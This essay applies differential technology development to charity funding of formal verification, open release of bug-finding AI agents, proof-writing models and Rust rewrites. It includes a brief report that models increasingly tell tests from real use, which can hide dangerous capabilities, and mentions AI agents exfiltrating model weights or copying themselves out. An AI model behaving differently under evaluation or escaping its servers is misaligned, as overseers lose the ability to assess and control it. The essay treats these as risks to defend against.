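A charity that wants to prevent disasters could pay for proofs about hospital software, a vaccine against a family of viruses, or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. All of these sound protective, but such judgements can be wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. The best-known guide to such choices is differential technology development, which aims to have protection in place before the danger arrives.

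### From siege defence to solar power

Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the basic idea to followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who developed ways of defending cities and taught them to states under attack. They hoped to make wars of aggression impractical.

The modern version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that nobody can reliably ban a technology that has large commercial potential and can be developed without rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little cheating does only a little damage. But a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a tiny robot that copies itself in the wild. Bostrom therefore proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, that meant promoting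 vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the online introduction *Differential technological development*, adds that it matters who develops a technology and "in what context".

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for governments, companies and charities. They call for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". That is, some technologies make others less dangerous, and it helps to have the protective ones early. Their model was clean energy, which governments have promoted because it can replace fuels that damage the climate.

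Bostrom divided technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues aim only to reduce "a specific risk", which makes the judgement easier. A funder can ask whether having a vaccine before a certain virus appears would save lives, without deciding whether biotechnology as a whole is good. The revision also presents the approach as one way to generate options, which still need a broader assessment. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea after its title.

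### If everything gets built in the end

The case for influencing the order in which technologies arrive is strongest if people will eventually build all the important ones anyway. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He argues that general progress in instruments and knowledge makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort succeeds. If he is right, funding can change when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

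The conjecture could be false. Bostrom points out that some capability might be too hard to reach however long people tried, or that people might never develop one that was within reach. The evidence for the conjecture is also rather one-sided, because old ideas that somebody eventually built are easier to notice than those nobody did. Sandberg, for example, mentions Charles Babbage, who imagined a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991.

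If the conjecture is true, a ban can only delay a technology. Suppose an attack becomes possible in year 10 and the defence against it in year 15, so that people are exposed for five years. A ban that delays the attack until year 13 cuts the exposure to two years, and a research programme that brings the defence forward to year 9 cuts it to zero. The ban is still useful, but only because the defence eventually arrives. If no defence were possible, the ban would only delay the attack by three years, and any other way of changing the order would also do no more than delay it.

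Sandberg gives a historical example of how much the order in which technologies arrive can matter. There was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He thinks that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

His survey of past bans suggests that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting materials and key components, and in 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. Bans tend to fail when people under many different authorities have strong reasons to want a technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s, the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad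 and largely failed, because anyone could copy the algorithms and code.

Programs that attack software are as easy to copy as encryption, so bringing defences forward is more promising than a ban. But Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, considers Bostrom too dismissive of imperfect bans. House locks won't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. Nielsen also notes that one company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and that American pressure has restricted its sales to China. Governments may therefore be able to delay a technology that depends on those chips, even if they can't stop people copying software.

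Speeding up protection also has a political advantage, because researchers usually resist cuts to their field but welcome new money. That advantage disappears if the money comes out of somebody else's budget.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues define a risk-increasing technology as one that does gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe. They distinguish three types of technology that reduce the risk. The examples in the third column are Sandberg's, and the last column applies the same distinctions to verified software.

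| Type | How it reduces the risk | Example | Example from verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at a coal power station | Repairing an existing library and proving that it has no memory errors |
| Defensive technology | Leaves the risky technology as it is but limits the harm | Seat belts | Using seL4 to keep a hacked copy of Linux away from a drone's flight controls |
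| Substitute technology | Does a similar job with less risk | Solar power instead of coal | Replacing OpenSSL with the verified library miTLS |

The last column treats flawed software as the risky technology. If the worry is instead about AI models that find and exploit flaws, all three examples are defensive, because they leave the models unchanged. A safety technology would then be something like a safeguard that makes a model refuse to write exploits. Verification tools and proof-writing AI don't fit neatly into any of these types. They are means of producing protective software, and people can also use them for other things. (When Sandberg lists "verification methods" among safety technologies, he means ways of checking that people obey an agreement.)

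These distinctions are useful because each type depends on different people. A safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever controls the risky one. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use. Military officers resented them, so installation lagged for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Defensive technologies don't need an attacker's cooperation, but everyone at risk has to install them. A substitute has to compete with the original on price and convenience, which miTLS struggled to do.

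### What makes a technology a good candidate?

Sandberg lists several conditions under which the strategy is likely to work. One of his clearest examples is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, and researchers are trying to get replacements into use before anyone builds one.

The new encryption removes the weakness that a quantum computer would exploit. Its causal link to the risk is simple and its main effects are direct, so people can evaluate it fairly easily. Sandberg is less optimistic about technologies that work through a long chain of consequences. Suppose a project succeeds only if five things happen in turn, each with probability 80%. Its overall chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%, but an evaluator who overestimates each step by ten percentage points would put it at about 59%.

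People also have to agree on what counts as success. Researchers can count road deaths before and after seat belts, but they can't measure the benefits of human enhancement that way because people disagree about whether enhancement is good. This condition comes from earlier work by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson on when technology can fix social problems. They also found that research helps most when it improves an existing, standardised technical core.

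Progress must also respond to funding. Money often goes furthest in a field that few people have studied, because the first investigations teach researchers a lot and later ones have to be increasingly extensive. Sandberg considers unglamorous work a good sign. Solar power shows what persistence can achieve. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many modules, each one costs 0.8^10, or 11%, of its original price. But somebody had to support solar power while it was still too expensive to compete.

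The technology should also spread widely enough to be available wherever the danger is, and low prices help with this. It may not spread if people prefer a more attractive alternative that does nothing about the risk. A company might be making this mistake if it buys a library because it is advertised as "verified", without checking what the proofs cover.

The protective technology must also be safe, or at least possible to make safe. Biologists have proposed giving genetically modified organisms a different genetic code to stop them from passing their genes to wild ones. Sandberg warns that such organisms could cause new problems if the code gave them an advantage over natural life, so biologists would have to prevent that too.

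His remaining condition is that several people or organisations should be able to evaluate and support the technology, so that one funder's mistaken refusal doesn't stop it.

Sandberg doesn't say how much weight each condition should have, and some of them conflict. A neglected technology may be easy to speed up, for instance, but it may be neglected because nobody wants to use it. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding the weak point in a proposal than for ranking proposals.

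### How much sooner, and sooner than what?

A technology can meet all of these conditions and still be a poor use of money if it would have arrived in time anyway. The counterfactual speed-up is how much earlier a technology arrives because of a given effort. The value of that speed-up depends on when the threat arrives.

Let T be the year in which the threat arrives, P the year in which the protection would be in use without the project, and s the speed-up in years. The project reduces the number of years in which people are exposed by

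max(0, P − T) − max(0, P − s − T)

If the threat arrives in year 5 and the project saves three years, we get:

| Protection in use without the project | Protection in use with the project | Exposed years avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | Year 1 | 0 |
| Year 7 | Year 4 | 2 |
| Year 12 | Year 9 | 3 |

The same three-year speed-up is worth nothing in the first row, because the protection would have been ready in time without it. Nobody knows T exactly, though, so early protection also has some value as insurance. If the threat were equally likely to arrive in year 2 or year 5, the project in the first row would avoid one exposed year on average.

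Capability spillover reduces the benefit. If the project in the bottom row also brought the threat forward from year 5 to year 3, people would be exposed for six years, only one fewer than without the project. If it brought the threat forward by four years, it would do more harm than good.

P is the year in which the protection is in *use*, so a proof hasn't changed P if the verified software hasn't reached the hospital's computers. A funder who wants to bring P forward might do better to pay for installation than for research.

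It is hard to estimate s. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects probably sped up the atomic bomb and the moon landing by a decade or more, but he calls them bad examples because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Several inventors often have the same idea at about the same time, and if a rival laboratory would have finished six months later, the speed-up is only six months. But a small project can speed up a "sleeping beauty" by decades. These are technologies, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances, that were possible long before anyone made the effort to build them.

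### Stealth aircraft and the problem of foresight

All this assumes that funders can tell which technologies will reduce risk. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him that the research had no significant military or economic value, and military censors allowed him to publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg questions whether anyone else can make such predictions when Cold War censors couldn't see the relevance of stealth technology.

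He replies that prediction is often unreliable but much easier in some cases than others. It is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists knew that nuclear bombs would be far more destructive than ordinary ones long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. It is also easier when progress is gradual. The falling cost of reading DNA, for example, suggests that people will eventually find it almost impossible to keep their genomes private. It also helps when a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, because people can observe the harm in one place and prepare for it elsewhere, as happened with cars.

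Ufimtsev's work doesn't fit any of these cases. It was theoretical, and its danger depended on an aircraft that nobody had designed. A funder should expect to misjudge research like that fairly often. But choosing a defence against a danger people already understand is easier than predicting every use of a new theory. Sandberg notes that people often disagree about a technology's consequences but tend to disagree less about what would make it safer.

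In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of how technologies depend on each other, which could show in advance which ones are dangerous. Such a map might have linked Ufimtsev's equations to aircraft, if somebody had thought to draw the connection. It would also help anyone looking for dangerous technologies, so its makers would have to decide who could see it.

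### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. People can still shape a new technology but know little about its effects, and by the time they understand the effects, the technology is hard to change. The dilemma seems to undermine any strategy that depends on early choices.

Protective technologies partly avoid the problem of timing because they can be useful even when they come late. Clean energy came after coal and airbags came after cars, but both still reduce harm. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that their approach can help even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. Delay can still make a protection less effective. Engineers say that security should be built in, not bolted on, and permissive action links are an example of a protection that arrived after the institutions around it had settled.

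A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, suggests considering separately whether people can know a technology's risks and whether they can control them. People know fairly well what a quantum computer could do to encryption, and they can still replace the encryption. With old industrial controllers, they know about the danger but can't easily replace the equipment. A funder might pay to deploy new encryption in the first case and to research cheaper replacements in the second. If both knowledge and control are poor, it makes sense to prefer small grants that are easy to stop.

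The same problem affects decisions about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. Either mistake is possible with a defensive use of AI. A regulator that required a particular type of proof for all medical devices today might lock in the wrong standard for years, but if it waited for conclusive evidence, hospitals might suffer many avoidable break-ins.

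The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but it describes how some companies responded to such uncertainty. In 2025, several of them could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards instead of waiting for proof of the danger. Safeguards are a good choice here because a company can relax them if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

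Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An AI defensive tool that performs well in tests therefore needs further checks once people are using it. A verified program is easier to judge in this respect because the proof covers its behaviour both in tests and in real use, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

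### Technologies with many uses

General-purpose technologies are the hardest to classify. Bostrom's original list of technologies worth promoting included information technology, surveillance and superintelligence. *Existential Risks* argues that a superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between inventing self-copying nanobots and deploying defences against them. Nielsen replies that a superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether such labels just follow the fears of the time. In 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI.

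Sandberg accepts that differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and usually mixed. He also reports that AI safety researchers still debate whether the world needs advanced AI soon to protect it from other dangers.

A funder can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing a narrower target. The effects of a better general model are very hard to add up. It is much easier to assess the effects of using an existing model to prove that a pacemaker's software has no memory errors. If the general technology is coming anyway, a funder can also influence who benefits first, as Project Glasswing tried to do by giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Neither approach shows that the general technology is good overall, but a funder needs to know that only when deciding whether it should exist.

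### When one mistaken funder is enough

Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories each consider publishing a discovery that would do more harm than good. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when altruistic people act on their own judgement in such situations, they take the action more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse, and their principle of conformity would discourage people from acting alone.

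The same arithmetic helps protective projects. If each of ten funders has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea, the chance that all ten reject it is only 0.6%. Sandberg therefore regards the curse as a point in favour of differential development, since one far-sighted funder is enough to start something useful.

The reply is incomplete, because funders don't know beforehand whether a project is protective or harmful. If they need only one approval, they get the blessing and the curse together. Requiring a second opinion changes the result considerably:

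| Approvals needed, out of ten | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the protective project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 95% |
| 3 | 1% | 83% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.01% |

With these numbers, requiring two or three approvals stops most of the mistakes and loses few of the good projects, while requiring unanimity stops nearly every project. The figures hold only if the funders decide independently. Ten funders who read the same essays and consult the same experts may all make the same mistake, and then extra approvals do little to prevent it.

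A rule like this also binds only those who accept it, so it can't stop a reckless laboratory from publishing. It is most useful for irreversible actions, such as releasing an organism or a powerful model's weights. A charity that pays for proofs about a software library can stop if the project goes badly, so it has less need to wait for a second approval.

### "Defensive" as a convenient label

People may also call something defensive because they already wanted to build it. Nielsen gives examples of how flexible the word is. Critics of President Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looked defensive, argued that it would make a country more likely to strike first, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. A country can call nuclear missiles defensive if it keeps them for retaliation, although they could destroy another country's cities. Bostrom treated forms of geoengineering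 that individuals could use on their own as a danger, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change.

Self-interest makes this worse. According to a reader's comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay sceptical of attempts to steer technology, one of the essay's arguments is that the people steering would have motives besides improving the world. Even Bostrom's 2002 paper treated developments as neutral if they helped attack and defence equally, but made an exception for those carried out by "countries we identify as responsible". That exception leaves room for convenient judgements, since most governments would identify their own country as responsible.

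Nielsen recommends that independent assessors from varied backgrounds evaluate projects repeatedly, and suggests that prediction markets might help. He also wants more historical research into which technologies had surprisingly good or bad effects. The commenter finds the essay's case against steering somewhat weak and, though unsure, thinks giving up on steering is probably wrong. Giving up would also leave the choice of technologies to groups with their own motives, such as companies looking for profits and armies looking for weapons.

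A funder can also ask a project's supporters whether they would still call it defensive if a rival built it first. Most people would be happy for a rival to have safer hospital software, but far fewer would want it to have a missile shield. The funder can also ask supporters to state in advance which results would lead them to stop. For example, a company that calls its bug-finding model defensive could agree to publish what share of the flaws it finds are fixed within three months, and to restrict access to the model if that share is too low.

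None of these checks addresses Nielsen's broader complaint that differential development assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who build it. Sandbrink and colleagues partly answer this by treating their approach as only one source of options. Other options can be mundane. If a clinic's software has flaws that the developers fixed last year, paying someone to install the updates may protect patients sooner than any new technology would.

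## When are the defensive benefits of verification enough to justify the work?

A funder can apply a strict test to any verification project by asking whether it would be worth doing if protection were its only benefit. A lot of money may depend on the answer. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the OpenAI Foundation alone will commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient to AI.

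A verification project is worth the work if the damage from the attacks it prevents would exceed its cost plus the harm it causes. Profit doesn't count as a benefit, because investors will probably fund a profitable project anyway, so a charity that pays for it changes little.

Hopes of solving AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) don't count either, because they would outweigh every other benefit. If someone thinks a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, that adds $1 billion to the project's expected value, and it no longer seems to matter whether any hospital installs the software. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* includes a similar hope that cheap verification tools will draw researchers away from riskier general AI. That could be a good reason to build the tools, but it needs separate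 evidence.

### A sum with invented figures

Suppose that attacks through one widely used library cost its users 100 a year, in millions of dollars. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Memory errors cause 40% of the losses. A proof would prevent 90% of those for anyone who runs the proved version, and 30% of users install it. The yearly benefit is

100 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 10.8

The project also does some harm. Before users have installed the fixes, attackers exploit a few of the flaws that the proof attempt exposes, which reduces the benefit by 1.5 a year. Capability spillover reduces it by another 2, leaving a net benefit of 7.3 a year.

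If somebody else would have finished the same proof 18 months later, the project gets credit only for those 18 months, which makes its total value about 11. A proof that costs $3 million passes the test, and one that costs $15 million fails, even though both protect the same people. (The leaked flaws might be a single cost of 1.5 instead of a yearly one. The total would then be 11.7, so this makes little difference.)

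The result depends heavily on how many users install the verified version. Each percentage point of users who install it adds $0.36 million a year in benefits, and the harms come to $3.5 million a year, so the project does more harm than good if fewer than about 10% install it. To repay its $3 million cost within 18 months, it needs about 15%.

The sum also assumes that attackers give up when the proof blocks them. Some will trick an employee or use another kind of flaw instead. If half of the blocked attacks succeed in some other way, the benefit halves:

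| Users who install the proved version | Net benefit per year if blocked attackers give up | Net benefit per year if half succeed another way |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| 30% | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 18.1 | 7.3 |

With 30% adoption, the project is now worth about 2.9 over 18 months, slightly less than the cheaper proof costs.

### Proving a widely used library

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used programs, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified versions. Its candidates include the compression library zlib (55,000 lines), the file-transfer library libcurl (149,000) and the database SQLite (156,000).

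When the essay came out, the labour required was a strong objection to verification. The essay's formula gives about 60 person-years for zlib, even with a tenfold speed-up from AI. Since then, Claude has verified the Linux kernel's version of zlib as one part of a larger project. Labour is now a much weaker reason not to verify software, so the decision depends mostly on who will install the verified code and who will maintain the proof.

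Adoption is hard to measure because this kind of project produces both bug fixes and a guarantee. The fixes help everyone who installs the update, whatever processor they have, but the guarantee that no further flaws of that kind remain applies only to the compiled version that was proved. Suppose the fixes alone would prevent 50% of the losses from memory errors, and the guarantee would prevent another 40%. A project that proved only a RISC-V version, which hardly any of the library's users run, would be worth 6 a year before harms instead of 10.8, and 2.5 after harms.

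The guarantee also lapses when developers change the code, unless someone updates the proof. A funder who pays for a proof but not its upkeep may get only a few months of protection. The essay acknowledges that frequent code changes are a key difficulty.

The people who run the project can influence several of these numbers. They can send fixes to the maintainers before they publish anything, and agree in advance with the makers of Linux distributions to include the proved version in an ordinary update. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests lending three or four verification engineers to any company or city that applies, which would help organisations that can't do the work themselves. With invented figures again, and spillover still at 2:

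| Conduct | Adoption | Cost of leaked flaws | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the flaws at once and leave adoption to chance | 10% | 4 | −2.4 |
| The original example | 30% | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Fix first, and arrange distribution in advance | 50% | 0.5 | 15.5 |

The defensive benefits alone justify verifying a library if it has many users who receive updates, attackers already exploit the kind of flaw that the proof rules out, and somebody has agreed to maintain the proof. Funders can overestimate the benefits if they count every copy in use. Libcurl runs on billions of devices, but a proof does nothing for any that will never get another update.

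### Openly releasing a bug-finding agent

The second project is an AI agent that searches software for flaws. Its developers would let anyone download it. Supporters of open release often appeal to the computer security tradition of publishing flaws once the software's developer has had time to fix them.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why that tradition makes sense for software flaws. Publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders if people work on a solution, a good solution exists, and that solution is easy to distribute. Software flaws largely meet these conditions, because developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

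Locks are a useful contrast. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in each building by hand.

Openly releasing a bug-finding agent is closer to the lock case than to typical computer security research. It lets attackers find every flaw the agent can detect, including those without a patch, while publishing a single patched flaw only tells them about one that users can already fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Almost every criminal falls in that zone when the agent needs only the name of a program.

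Giving defenders a head start greatly reduces exposure. Suppose the agent can find 200 flaws that nobody else knows about, and defenders close ten a week, counting a flaw as closed once users have installed the fix. If the developers release the agent immediately, attackers can use 200 flaws in the first week, 190 in the second, and so on, for a total of 2,100 flaw-weeks of exposure. If defenders get the agent 12 weeks before release, only 80 flaws are left on release day, and the total falls to 360.

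But if 60 of the flaws are in software that nobody maintains, those 60 alone add 3,120 flaw-weeks in the first year after release, however long the head start was.

Project Glasswing gives some evidence about how well early access works. CyberScoop reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Mozilla has a security team and updates its users' browsers automatically, so it could make good use of a head start. Most other maintainers lagged far behind, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that Anthropic would not release enough detail for outsiders to understand why. A developer that gives defenders early access should therefore publish how many flaws they have fixed, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell when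 defenders have had enough time.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument the developers may make, that delay is pointless because a rival will soon release something similar. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because if each laboratory justifies publishing by saying the others will, all of them will publish. Delay matters less if *attackers* can already do the same thing. An agent would give attackers little if it were no better than the free models that sellers of vulnerabilities reportedly already use.

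Immediate open release of an agent that is clearly better than existing ones fails the test. Early access for defenders passes if they fix the flaws they find. Open release could pass later, once similar tools are common and most of the flaws in maintained software have been fixed. Until then, the developers can publish patches and test results without releasing the agent. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly recommend putting extra effort into defensive tools and releasing those selectively, to give a publication a "defensive bias".

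### Training another proof-writing model

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes the riskier bet of making AI so much better at verification that people could verify programs of more than a million lines. Atlas Computing's proposal, whose sources date from early 2024 or before, has a similar goal. It recommends developing new types of AI that produce checkable output instead of making general language models more capable.

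Since then, general language models have done much of what these proposals were meant to achieve, and they can overtake slower projects. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a community effort to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He expected it to take several years. Claude then finished such a proof in 11 days, in what Anthropic describes as a test of whether it could make any progress.

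The British research agency ARIA had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning AI models to help provide mathematical safety guarantees. It moved the money to building tools because frontier AI was improving faster than it had expected.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, give similar advice about specialised tools for writing secure code. They warn that companies with frontier models may eventually outperform such tools, and think shared benchmarks and datasets will stay useful longer.

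Even a small speed-up in AI can outweigh the benefit of earlier proofs. Suppose a charity's model brings forward the proofs of ten libraries like the one in the example by a month, which is worth 10 × 10.8 ÷ 12 = 9. Spillover from better AI can affect all software, including the great majority that nobody has proved anything about. If attacks on all software cost 5,000 a year, a 0.2% increase for one year adds 10 to that cost, which is more than the benefit of 9.

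The defensive benefits alone don't justify training another general proof-writing model. A funder who mainly wants more proofs can pay to use an existing model. The case for training a new one would be much stronger if the leading laboratories stopped letting outsiders use their models for this work, or charged more than hospitals and volunteers could afford.

### Building reusable specifications and sounder checkers

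Good specifications become more valuable when proofs take less work to write. Tolmach and Klaus say the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specifying and modelling what the program should do. They also say a formal model can be useful before anyone completes a proof, because developers can check a program against it during fuzzing and after every code change.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* recommends libraries of specifications that apply to many systems. If a specification costs $500,000 to write and review and saves each project that uses it $50,000, the total savings exceed the cost once eleven projects have used it.

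Some security properties suit formal verification well because they hardly depend on what a program is for. Gekker and colleagues suggest proving that a network cannot send out more than a fixed amount of data. If an AI company's model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the proved limit is one gigabyte a day, an intruder would need nearly three years to steal the whole model over that network. Anyone with large secret files could use the same specification, whether the thief is a spy, an employee or an AI agent.

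Another proposal is to build tools that prove an AI's rewrite of a program behaves the same way as the original. Developers could reuse the specification "give the same answers as the old version" for almost any program, even one whose purpose nobody wrote down. But a rewrite that met this specification would also keep the old version's mistakes, so the approach is better suited to making software faster or moving it to a safer language than to finding errors in its logic.

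Reusing a specification saves work but also spreads its mistakes. If 50 projects rely on a specification that is too weak, all 50 have the same gap and are trusted more than they should be. A funder should therefore also pay for independent review of the specification and for tests that check whether deliberately broken programs still satisfy it.

Fixing soundness bugs in checkers has the same advantage of scale, because one repair protects every later proof. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes paying people to find these bugs in tools such as Lean, Rocq, Kani and Verus. It also proposes listing them in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, since other security tools increasingly depend on the checkers.

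Publishing a soundness bug after a repair is usually safe by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria. A small team can fix the checker for everyone, and users can then rerun their old proofs in the new version. The bug is not much use to an ordinary criminal because it doesn't provide a way into anyone's computer. But it could help someone pass off malicious code as verified, which is a good reason to repair the checker before publishing.

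Writing specifications passes most easily of the four projects. It gives attackers little, and its spillover is probably small compared with that of training a model, although AI companies could use the specifications as training exercises. But a specification protects nobody until somebody proves that a program meets it and installs that program. A funder should choose specifications that a software project has already asked for, because others may go unused.

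### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

A project can pass the test and still be worse than something else the funder could buy. Gekker and colleagues tried to rank 68 ways of improving AI security. Fourteen experts took part in a workshop to rate the importance of each, seven more estimated the effort, and researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

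| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification of security properties | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| A public collection of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

These scores look bad for verification, but they need careful interpretation. The researchers converted a rating of 4 out of 5 into 10 points and a rating of 5 into 100. With 14 experts, one expert raising a rating from 4 to 5 would add 6.4 points to the average, which is more than the gap between the first two rows. The verification project was also mainly about preventing AI agents from taking actions such as copying themselves to outside computers, so its score is little evidence of the value of proving a compression library correct. The effort estimates also predate the large proof projects of late 2026.

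The "+ 1" in the formula divides the credit equally among a new project and the existing ones, so if nine teams are already at work, a new team gets 10% of the credit. That share seems fair if the new team is building a tenth proof-writing model, since the models would do much the same job, but it is much too small if the team is verifying a library the other nine haven't touched.

The ranking isn't neutral either, because several of the people who produced it work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, including one whose products are close to the verification project. They disclosed these ties, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

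The strongest rival to proving old code may be rewriting it in a language that prevents memory errors. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from an American think tank, would spend $100 million on using AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust, at about $1 a line. It estimates savings of around $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. Each memory flaw removed then saves

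0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the translation would have to remove about 74,000 memory flaws, or one for every 1,350 lines. If there were only a tenth as many flaws, the project would save $200 million, which is still twice its cost. But IFP's stated assumptions don't include an adoption rate. With that few flaws and only 30% of users switching to the translated code, the savings would fall to $60 million, which is less than the project would cost.

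Android's experience suggests that memory-safe languages can have a large effect. IFP reports that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. If the number of other vulnerabilities stayed the same, the number of memory errors fell by about 90%.

An organisation that chooses software for many people can also get them to switch. Prossimo's *Four Years of Momentum* reports that a memory-safe version of sudo, the program that gives Linux users administrator rights, became the default in the popular Ubuntu system in late 2025. Millions of users got it without choosing it. Prossimo was still looking for adopters for Rustls, its replacement for OpenSSL.

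If memory errors are the only concern, rewriting a library in Rust will often be better than verifying the existing code. The Rust compiler checks its memory-safety rules again every time developers change the program, so they have no separate proof to maintain, although they can switch off some of the checks in sections marked "unsafe". Verification is the better choice when other programs depend on the old library's exact behaviour, or when the danger is something Rust doesn't prevent, such as a mistake in an encryption scheme.

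A funder doesn't always have to choose between rewriting code in Rust and formally verifying it. DARPA has given $5 million to a team from four universities to build tools that convert C into Rust with formal verification, as University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes. IFP also sees Rust as a step towards verification, because a Rust program already has some of the guarantees that a larger proof would need.

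The other alternative to verification is faster patching. Galois, which sells verification work, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that faster patching can't work, because attackers need only one of the remaining flaws. Its main example is again Mozilla, which used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois thinks this "should terrify you".

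The number could also be good news, because Mozilla may have been using up a limited supply of flaws. If so, it should find far fewer in later months with the same effort. If it keeps finding hundreds a month, including old flaws that earlier searches missed, Galois's argument for proof becomes much stronger. One month of data isn't enough to tell which is happening.

Patching is a good use of money for a browser with a large security team and automatic updates, but a poor one for a pump controller that the operator can take offline only once a year. If the operator has to replace a component during that shutdown, a formally verified version is worth paying much more for, because any flaw in it will remain for another year.
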